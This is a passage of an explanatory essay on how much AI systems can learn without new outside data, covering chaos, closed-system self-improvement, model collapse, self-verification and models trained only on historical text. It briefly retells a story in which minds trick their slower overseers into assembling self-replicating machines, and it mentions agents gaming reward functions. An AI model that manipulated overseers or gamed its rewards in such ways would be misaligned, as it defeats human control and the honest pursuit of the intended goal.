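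Another reply is that the system can do the mathematics in advance. Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. A superintelligence might develop this geometry, and many possible theories of gravity, without a webcam. This is a good argument for the weak claim, and it explains why the second grid in the story could be so informative. It doesn't support the strong claim, because mathematics can show which theories are possible but not which one is true of our universe.

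Some commenters tried to find more evidence in the pictures, such as the way drops of water on an apple bend light, or the pattern in the colours of sunlight that puzzled physicists before quantum theory. titotal answered that a webcam records only three colour values per pixel, which is far too few to reconstruct that pattern. Others suggested ruling out laws under which apples, cameras and AI systems couldn't exist. He had anticipated this by using computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass, made by programs that contain no theory of gravity. A system that sees only pictures can't assume that the laws of physics produced them directly.

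In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a program that discovered laws of motion from fairly little data, but with a lot of help. It found conserved quantities, such as energy, in the motion of pendulums and springs. Critics pointed out that the researchers had given it positions and speeds instead of raw video, chosen heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky agreed that the result wasn't evidence for his claim. People had already decided what to measure and what to ignore, which is most of what a system with a webcam would have to do for itself.

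None of this refutes Yudkowsky's broader point that people use their observations inefficiently. A better physicist might have explained Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein did, but only by using measurements that astronomers had already made.

### How chaos limits prediction

Knowing the exact laws that govern a system isn't always enough to predict what it will do. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty grows exponentially. The weather is the usual example. According to the paper, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when the historical averages for a place give better forecasts.

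If an error starts at size $e_0$ and doubles every *T* days, it reaches size *E* after

$$t=T\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}\ \text{days}$$

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. An error of 0.01 °C in today's temperature will grow to 3 °C in about 12 days. Measurements a thousand times finer allow about ten more doublings, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, which extends the forecast by about 15 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 15 more. A forecast for a year ahead would require measurements more than $10^{70}$ times finer than the original ones. Quantum physics makes that impossible, because it leaves some uncertainty in the position and motion of every atom.

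This is compatible with Solomonoff's bound, which compares a predictor's probabilities with the true ones. If nothing anyone could measure helps predict whether it will rain on a day three months away, the ideal predictor will give the usual rate of rain for that season.

Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence still helps with chaotic systems. A forecaster can often predict averages long after individual events become unpredictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they present this as an open question.

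Chaos is much less of an obstacle to learning physical laws than to making predictions with them, since simple systems such as a falling apple are not chaotic. It may also matter less to an engineer than to a forecaster, because an engineer can choose parts that behave predictably.

### Could an AI design technology without experiments?

The ending of *That Alien Message* raises the question of how much can be inferred from very little data. The aliens who sent the message turn out to be slow and not very clever, and the humans gain access to their version of the internet. The humans read a few physics papers, simulate the aliens' chemistry, and order protein-like molecules from laboratories. They then trick an alien into mixing the vials, and the molecules assemble into tiny machines that build better machines. The design works the first time, but it draws on the aliens' own experiments.

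People who think something like this is possible point out that a designer needs only one design that works, without having to predict everything, and can restrict itself to materials whose behaviour it can calculate. They add that a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes in long calculations than people do. One defender compares the sceptics to someone in the 1500s who insists nobody will ever know what the sun is made of because nobody can go there. He also suggests that a plan could have tests built into it, so the designer wouldn't need a laboratory or repeated rounds of results and revisions.

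Sceptics reply that engineers have learned to make reliable parts by testing them. The basic equations of quantum physics may be known, but solving them for a large molecule in a warm, crowded liquid is often beyond any practical computer. titotal adds that intelligence can't make up for a lack of the right observations at the right scale. Even the sun is a mixed example. Astronomers identified its elements without going there, but they did so by comparing its light with that of substances heated in laboratories on Earth.

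AlphaFold's success with protein structures is similarly ambiguous. It shows that computation can replace many experiments in a field where prediction once looked hopeless. But AlphaFold was trained on the results of earlier experiments, so its success is better evidence that a model can make good use of existing experimental data than that it can do without such data.

The protein binders that Claude designed without experiments, about 27% of which worked, give a rough idea of the odds. Suppose a machine needs ten different parts, each with this chance of working. If the designer has to choose one version of each part without testing, the chance that all ten work is $0.27^{10}$, or about 1 in 490,000. If the machine can include ten versions of each part and needs only one of them to work, the chance rises to

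$$\big(1-0.73^{10}\big)^{10}\approx 64\%$$

Redundancy on this scale would make designing without tests look much more promising if, as the calculation assumes, faulty versions do no harm and each version fails or succeeds independently. The binders didn't meet the second condition, since the 90 designs for one target produced no confirmed success. Those designs presumably shared some flaw, in which case more versions of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A plan with built-in tests could detect such a failure and switch to a different approach, but those tests would be experiments.

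## What a system can learn with no new data from outside

A system that cannot run experiments and receives no new records still has its stored data and computing time. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that these can be enough for the system to improve far beyond what its initial data contain.

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls a system closed if nothing enters it from outside. The system contains a learner, which he calls the agent, and the agent's tools and stored data. An observer outside the system judges whether the agent is getting better but cannot pass that judgement in. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a program that checks answers. Schaul calls this self-improvement when the agent's outputs also affect what it learns from later, as when a chess program trains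 on games against itself. If the system works entirely in language, he calls the process Socratic learning, because Socrates refined ideas through questions and answers without collecting observations.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

According to Schaul, an agent in a closed system can master any ability if it meets three conditions, which he calls feedback, coverage and scale.

The feedback has to be informative and aligned. Informative feedback arrives often enough, soon enough and with little enough noise to learn from. Aligned feedback, unlike a reward the agent can game, gives higher scores to what the observer wants however long the agent trains on it. If the feedback is wrong, nothing in a closed system can correct it.

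Coverage means the agent's data represent the whole range of situations the observer cares about. This is hard to maintain because the agent generates its own data, which may gradually narrow to a small part of that range. Even a perfect judge can assess only the answers the agent proposes.

Scale means enough memory and computing time. Schaul mostly sets this condition aside, on the grounds that computing power may keep growing.

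His example is a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The observer cares only whether the system has found a proof. Inside the system, an agent reads and writes mathematics, and a proof checker such as Lean tests its proofs. The system also has a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the fixed collection. Lemmas earn nothing by themselves, but good ones help the agent prove more theorems, so training should favour reusable lemmas. The stock of proved results grows, and at some point it may include the Riemann hypothesis.

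The checker makes the feedback reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is aligned. If a slightly different proof of an old theorem counts as new, for example, the agent could collect points forever without getting any closer to the hypothesis. Coverage could fail if proving the hypothesis needs ideas from a branch of mathematics that neither collection covers. Scale is also a more serious condition than Schaul's treatment suggests. A program could in principle try every possible proof, but if the shortest correct one has 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there are about $10^{1699}$ candidates of that length, so the agent has to learn which ones to try.

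Schaul points out that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem because proof checkers exist. He thinks no current training method has sufficient feedback for language in general. Next-token prediction gives no guidance beyond the training text. With human ratings, the system would no longer be closed, and an agent can exploit a reward model that imitates them. He proposes that agents play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. Another critic would decide which games to continue, based on how they had turned out. No single score would then have to be perfect, but that critic would also be inside the closed system, with nobody to correct it. The paper is conceptual and tests none of this.

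Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers who have been talking, undisturbed, since the time of Socrates. They might well have discovered most of modern number theory, but it is much harder to see how they would have learned that Jupiter has moons.

### Missing data and missing computation

A theorem called the data processing inequality explains the difference between number theory and Jupiter's moons. Let *W* be an unknown fact about the world, *X* the data that a system has stored, and *Y* anything it computes from those data. Then

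$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The theorem covers every kind of processing, including kinds that involve random choices. A system can summarize its data, rewrite them or stage a debate about them, but the result will never contain more information about *W* than the data did.

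Suppose that one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that nothing in the stored data depends on which it is. Identifying it takes 10 bits of information, and the stored data provide none. Even after a century of computation, the system's guess would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. With access to the samples, the system could find the contaminated one by testing a mixture of half the remaining samples each time. This would take ten tests, each supplying one bit from outside.

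Factoring a large number is the opposite case. Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,633, so anyone who has the number has enough information to find 89 and 97. The same is true of a 600-digit product of two primes, although trying every possible divisor could take about $10^{300}$ divisions and no known method is practical on an ordinary computer. A system that found the factors would learn something without any new data, and it could check its answer by multiplying. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the stored data already determined the answer.

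The new alloy's melting point falls between these cases. The equations of quantum physics and the alloy's composition presumably determine it, and both could be in the stored data. Melting depends on how the free energy of the solid, a quantity that combines energy with disorder, compares with that of the liquid. For many metals, the difference between the two changes by only about 9 joules per mole with each degree. An error of 250 joules per mole, roughly a thousandth of the energy that holds a typical metal together, would therefore shift the answer by 28 degrees, which is the whole gap between 612 and 640.

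Solving the equations exactly takes exponentially more computing time as the number of electrons grows, so physicists use approximations. They usually test an approximation by comparing its results with measurements. A closed system could do this with old measurements of similar alloys, so it might calculate a melting point of 612 and have good reason to trust it. But if a particular ingot contains an unrecorded impurity, the system can't determine that ingot's melting point from stored data, just as it couldn't with the contaminated sample.

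### Information for a learner with limited time

Classical information theory does not account for the computation needed to extract information, which makes learning without data look like a contradiction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure fit in a short program. By the classical measures, the trained network therefore contains hardly more information than that program, even though its parameters take up megabytes and it plays better than any person.

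Finzi and colleagues resolve this by limiting the learner's computing time. They consider only programs that can both generate data and assign probabilities to data within a time limit *T*, and they look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\ \Big\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the surprisal that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with this much time can extract. The remaining surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

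A 100-bit program that gives each bit in a million-bit dataset a 50% chance of being 1 describes the dataset in 1,000,100 bits. A 20,000-bit program that captures some regularities might encode the data in 700,000 bits, for a total of 720,000. If no program within the time limit achieves a lower total, the data have an epiplexity of 20,000 bits. A 500-bit program might also reproduce the data exactly but take a year to run. A learner with unlimited time would use that program and have very little to learn, whereas a time-limited learner has to store 20,000 bits of shortcuts.

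Chess is similar. A player with unlimited time could work out every possible continuation from the rules and would need no strategy. AlphaZero can't do that, so its network stores patterns that help it choose good moves quickly.

Finzi and colleagues also measured how much structure a computation can create. They used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that update at each step by a fixed rule based on neighbouring cells. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the initial one. Rule 15 produces a repetitive pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder, and the models kept improving as training continued. Although the three rules are about equally short and take the same time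 to run, only rule 54 gave the models much to learn, so more machine-made data is not necessarily more useful.

Even the order of the stored data can affect how much a model learns from it. When the researchers put the final position of each chess game before its moves instead of after them, models with enough computing time predicted the games less well but extracted more structure from them. To predict the moves, a model had to work out how the game could have reached that position.

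The theory doesn't establish whether the structure is useful, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A model may learn a lot about rule 54 that never helps it with anything else. Computation can also create structure for a limited learner without adding information about which of the 1,024 samples is contaminated.

### Games, proofs and programs

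AlphaZero improved by playing both sides of each game. For each move, it used its network to guide a search through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search favored and the winner. Its developers reported in 2018 that it had played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The rules of chess gave it perfectly aligned feedback, because they settle who has won. They also helped with coverage, since every possible position in a game follows from a single starting position.

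Mathematics has no such starting position. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepMind therefore needed a large supply of problems for AlphaProof, its system for writing formal proofs. The team first trained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement in Lean and trained on the attempts that succeeded. Silver and Sutton count whole proofs, so their figures for AlphaProof don't exactly match these counts of steps and statements.

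When the language model mistranslated a problem, the result was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could practice proving or disproving, so the error did little harm. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement means what the original author intended.

AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem. Together with a geometry system, it scored as high as a silver medallist, but it needed days of computation, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For very hard problems, it generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those first. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points over what it achieved with 12 chip-hours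 of search per problem. During this practice, the only feedback on its attempts came from Lean.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the human-written problems. In this system, a language model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then practises predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that makes the program produce a given output, or reconstructing the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Python checks the model's answers.

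The model is also rewarded for proposing problems of the right difficulty. If it solves a proposed problem in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the system solves in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. This is a simple way to maintain coverage, since problems stop earning rewards once they become too easy.

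Practising on programs also improved the models' mathematics. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for a version specialized in code. Over mathematics and coding combined, the best model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier systems trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. "Zero data" is misleading because the models had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code. Some of the gain may have come from making better use of abilities they already had.

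| System | What people supplied | What gave correct feedback | What that feedback cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | The rules, which settle who won | Anything outside the game |
| AlphaProof | Mathematical text, proofs and about a million problems | Lean's proof checker | Whether a formal statement means what its author intended |
| Absolute Zero | A pretrained language model and Python | The output of the program | Whether the program is good for anything |

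In each system, the rules of a game, a logic or a programming language determine the right answer, and a program can check whether the learner has found it using little compute. If the agent trained on melting points from a simulator instead, its feedback would be only as accurate as the simulator.

### Model collapse

Training on machine-made data without a checker can make a model worse. Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the basic loop of fitting a model to real data, generating artificial data from it, fitting a new model to that data, and repeating. A model as simple as a bell curve is enough to show the decline.

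Suppose the strengths of a large family of alloys follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 20. A researcher measures *M* of them and fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample's mean is in the middle of the sample, so these distances are slightly smaller on average than the distances from the true mean. The expected variance is therefore $(1-1/M)$ times the true one. If she draws *M* new values from the fitted curve, refits and repeats this *t* times in all, the expected variance is

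$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)^t\sigma^2$$

With *M* = 100, each round removes only 1% of the variance on average, which leaves an average of about 37% after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep a wide curve raise this average, so the typical result is worse. In about half of all runs, less than 13% of the variance remains, so the standard deviation falls from 20 MPa to below about 7.3 MPa. About one in 740 alloys in the original family was stronger than 360 MPa. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 7.3 MPa, such alloys would practically never occur. The mean also drifts, with a root-mean-square error of about 16 MPa.

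Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* corrects the variance formula and keeps the average variance constant. But each run still accumulates random errors, and almost every run eventually shrinks towards a single value.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that similar things happen to real generative models, including the small language model OPT. According to the summary of their work in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), errors accumulate in early collapse and the model drifts away from the true distribution, then rare events disappear for good in late collapse. In one example from the 2024 paper, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation.

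Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024) that this loop discards the real data after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. If each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated so far, the errors stay limited. The bell curve shows why. If the researcher adds 100 generated values to the pile in each round and refits to the whole pile, the new values are an ever smaller part of it. The *k*-th fit then reduces the expected variance by a factor of only $1-1/(Mk^2)$, so that in the long run

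$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\infty^2]}{\sigma^2}=\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{Mk^2}\Big)\approx 98.4\%\quad\text{for } M=100$$

A closed system can do this because it already stores the original data. But preventing the loss doesn't by itself teach the system more. The data processing inequality implies that even after a million generated values, the best estimate of the average strength is still based on the 100 real measurements.

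Later work has mostly studied how much real data it takes to keep models stable. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines diffusion models, which many image generators use. In an example with ten-dimensional artificial data, the output stayed stable when 90% of the training data in each round were fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses the long-run effect of repeatedly training on a model's own output when the share of fresh data is constant. These systems aren't closed, because the fresh data come from outside.

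Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. But *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. Developers who keep their old data and filter what they add are in a much better position than the researcher who refits her curve only to its own output, though how much filtering helps depends on what does the filtering.

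### When a model checks its own answers

If no proof checker or interpreter is available, a model can try to judge its own output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a common procedure in which a model generates many answers, scores them itself and trains on those with high scores. They define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy after filtering}-\text{accuracy before filtering}$$

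Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its own check accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers generated, the check accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap between this and the model's original 40% is 24 percentage points, so training on the accepted answers should improve the model. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and the training would teach the model nothing about which answers are right.

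The researchers tested this on several families of language models, with 128 answers to each question. On grade-school mathematics, medium-sized and large models could improve with a suitable way of scoring their answers, but the smallest mostly couldn't. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 percentage point at every size, although the largest model got 41% of its answers right. If a model doesn't know who won an election, it usually can't tell which of its guesses is right.

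Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only models good enough to check them benefited from this. The gap was zero for most models and very large for the biggest. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was right 8.8% of the time before filtering and about 26% afterwards, while the version with 7 billion parameters was right 2.1% of the time and gained nothing.

Repeating the procedure soon stopped helping. On the mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. This is probably because a model trained on answers that passed its own check tends to repeat the mistakes the check missed. Song and colleagues also found that the answers became less varied. After several rounds, the model was more likely than before to get a question right at least once in a few attempts, but less likely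 to do so in many attempts. Rare correct answers had apparently disappeared along with the wrong ones, much as the strongest alloys disappeared from the bell curve.

These models are now old. Among the large models, those pretrained with more computation could remove a larger share of their remaining errors by filtering, at least with some ways of scoring. Current models may therefore gain more from checking themselves, but they would still need another source of information to correct a mistake that they consistently fail to recognize.

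In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can sometimes recognize a fact before they can recall it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject wrong ones before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers also faded faster than their ability to recognize them. This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap on trivia, but Davidson and colleagues mainly tested the models on wrong answers the models hadn't produced. Models are probably worse at rejecting their own mistakes, which they already rate as plausible.

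A closed system might therefore recover some facts that its training data contained but that it can't readily recall, but it can't recover facts that hardly appeared in the data. Davidson and colleagues tested leading models from OpenAI and Google on share-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the facts that had been written about most. They never became reliable at both recalling and recognizing the lottery numbers, which had been written about least.

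When the researchers updated a fact by continuing training on sentences with a new answer, the models gave the new answer but also kept confirming the old one. Suppose a model learns from an early paper that the alloy melts at 640 °C, and later trains on papers that give 612. It may correctly answer 612 when asked for the melting point, then agree with a user who suggests 640. Checking its own answers might not remove the old figure, because the newer papers didn't say that 640 was wrong.

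## Models whose training text stops at a past date

Training a language model only on text from before some past date lets researchers directly test what a system can work out without new data. Anything the model gets right about later events, inventions or theories must come from the old text, and researchers can check its answers against what happened next.

A model whose training text stops at a given date can't draw on later facts. Telling a current model to ignore those facts would be much cheaper, but Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that such instructions often fail. They gave Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, cutoffs up to nine years before each of 900 historical events and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The right answer was always no, but the model gave it only 72% of the time with a plain instruction. This rose to about 90%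 when the model first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years. Questions about the indirect effects of later events were harder. GPT-4o got 50% of these right with the plain instruction and only 25% when the prompt also asked it to think step by step, perhaps because the reasoning brought back later facts.

### talkie

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest of this kind that they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because US copyright on earlier works has expired.

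One test of how well talkie predicted the future measured its surprisal per byte of text on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most markedly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But surprisal depends on unfamiliar words as well as unexpected events, and a sentence from 1995 may not contain many more words that are new to talkie than one from 1965. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that talkie could predict the 1990s as well as the 1960s.

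A second test used the programming language Python, which didn't exist until decades after the cutoff. Models trained on pre-1931 text got a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each new problem. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though results improved slowly with larger training runs. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. This is weak evidence, because swapping one sign is among the first changes anyone would try.

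They also trained a twin model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation. talkie did worse on average on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language and number tasks. Transcription errors probably explain part of the remaining gap, because software had to read the old text from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The comparison with the twin therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the text's age.

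Turning talkie into a chatbot introduced modern influence. The team began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during further training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier, smaller talkie answered in listicles after this process. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges in future. They also planned a GPT-3-level successor for summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text.

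### How later facts get in

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and several of his laws but got some of the dates wrong. It also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from modern books misdated in a library catalogue, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. The team had filtered the text for anachronistic phrases, but the filter missed some.

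In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep later facts out more strictly. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. For fine-tuning, they accepted only responses whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the". They then tested several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The historical models' surprisal began to rise around their cutoffs, while that of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed flat. The rise therefore didn't occur just because later events are harder for any model to predict.

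They also asked the models to explain 1,744 of these events, chosen because a modern model could date them correctly. The table shows the share of events for which each model gave correct information that was not in the question. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on text up to 1900.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before chat training | 8.8% | 0.3% |
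| talkie, after chat training | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are only partly reassuring. TypewriterLM could explain just a fifth of the earlier events, though its training text presumably covered many of them, so the text may also have covered later events that the model couldn't explain. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series, which the library had dated by the year each series began.

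Leaks are even harder to prevent when books have no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on classical Chinese texts meant to date from 1840 or earlier. His first method dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. After redating the books and removing suspicious passages, he tested the new model on court annals that historians compiled later. The ratio of its surprisal to a modern model's was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820.

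But the rise was gradual and began decades before 1840. The court chronicles in the training text stop in 1820, and when Liu added later chronicles to the training text of a smaller model, the increase shrank from 33% to 16%. Surprisal depends on which sources about a period a model's training text includes, so a rise at the cutoff doesn't show how foreseeable the later events were.

### General relativity from a 1911 library

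Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Unlike a video of a falling apple, a 1911 library described the theory of electromagnetism, special relativity, the unexplained part of Mercury's motion, and experiments showing that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion.

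The cutoff year greatly affects how much the model has to discover. Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun should bend passing starlight. A model trained on the German physics journals up to 1911 would therefore start with the central idea of general relativity and have to find the mathematics, while a model whose text ended in 1906 would have to find both.

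Neither talkie nor TypewriterLM is a good candidate for this test. talkie's training text extends 15 years past general relativity. TypewriterLM's cutoff is about right, but its training text is in English, and it correctly answered only 43% of a set of easy grade-school science questions, when guessing would get about 25%. If it failed to find general relativity, we would learn little about what a better model could do with the same training text. A success would need careful checking, because a single misdated textbook could contain the theory, or a modern model acting as judge could steer training towards it.

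### The argument that language models cannot make the leap

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that current language models could not have invented the theory. He uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AI is good at induction and increasingly good at deduction but lacks abduction. His argument has four steps:

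1. Induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. A system rewarded for fitting data would have had practically no error to reduce. Astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet they called Vulcan.
2. Deduction could not have led there either, because it needs assumptions to start from and cannot supply new ones.
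3. Einstein found the new assumption by imagining physical experience. Someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and someone in an accelerating lift in deep space would see dropped objects "fall" together, just as on Earth.
4. Language models process descriptions of such experiences but have no senses with which to simulate them.

In Newton's physics, an object's acceleration *a* in a gravitational field of strength *g* follows from

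$$m_i\,a=m_g\,g$$

where $m_i$ measures how hard the object is to accelerate and $m_g$ how strongly gravity pulls on it. Everything falls at the same rate because the two masses are equal, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why they should be. Einstein's lift suggests a reason, which is that gravity and acceleration are the same effect.

Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that AI could in principle have caught the mistaken assumption that delayed Einstein by two years. To supply the missing step, he proposes simulated worlds in which a model can act, so that it could cut the lift's cable instead of only watching a video of a lift.

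The first step is weaker than it looks, because the old data helped Einstein reject a wrong theory and recognize a better one, even if they may not have started his search. Zahavy mentions that Einstein knew his 1913 draft theory gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit, about 18 arcseconds a century instead of 43. Astronomers had also looked for Vulcan during several eclipses by 1911 without finding it, so a system that preferred the extra planet would have had to explain those failures.

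Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, dispute that the leap takes imagined physical experience. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who in 1900 was trying to explain the light that hot objects give off. In classical physics, every mode of vibration has the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* a constant. Since there is no limit to the number of high-frequency modes, the total is infinite. Planck assumed that energy comes in units of *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a new constant, which makes the average

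$$\bar E=\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}$$

At a frequency where one unit is ten times *kT*, this is only about 1/2,200 of the classical value, so the energy at high frequencies no longer adds up to infinity. Planck didn't need to imagine a fall to reach this idea.

The example counts against the fourth step, but the history gives less support to Balani and Panda's other claim, that induction couldn't have supplied the idea. In October 1900 new measurements showed that the accepted formula failed at long wavelengths. Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements, and only then introduced units of energy to derive it. He began with curve fitting, which is what Zahavy says machines do well. The infinite total that Balani and Panda present as his motive became a famous problem later.

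Balani and Panda report two further objections. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another, largely deductive route that treats gravity as the exchange of particles. But that route starts from quantum field theory, which nobody had in 1911. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognizing that two known structures are the same, as with the two kinds of mass, and that a diagram can be enough for this.

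They propose that a system will abandon a basic assumption only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows until it does. They prove that a language model with fixed parameters faces no such penalty, since the uncertainty in its output depends only on its parameters, its settings and the text it receives. But the same is true of any fixed program, including one that finds new proofs, so this result doesn't show that the penalty is necessary. They suggest tests of their idea but haven't run them.

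Models have helped to produce new mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample rules out the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. It doesn't settle Zahavy's narrower claim, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

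### Hiding the names

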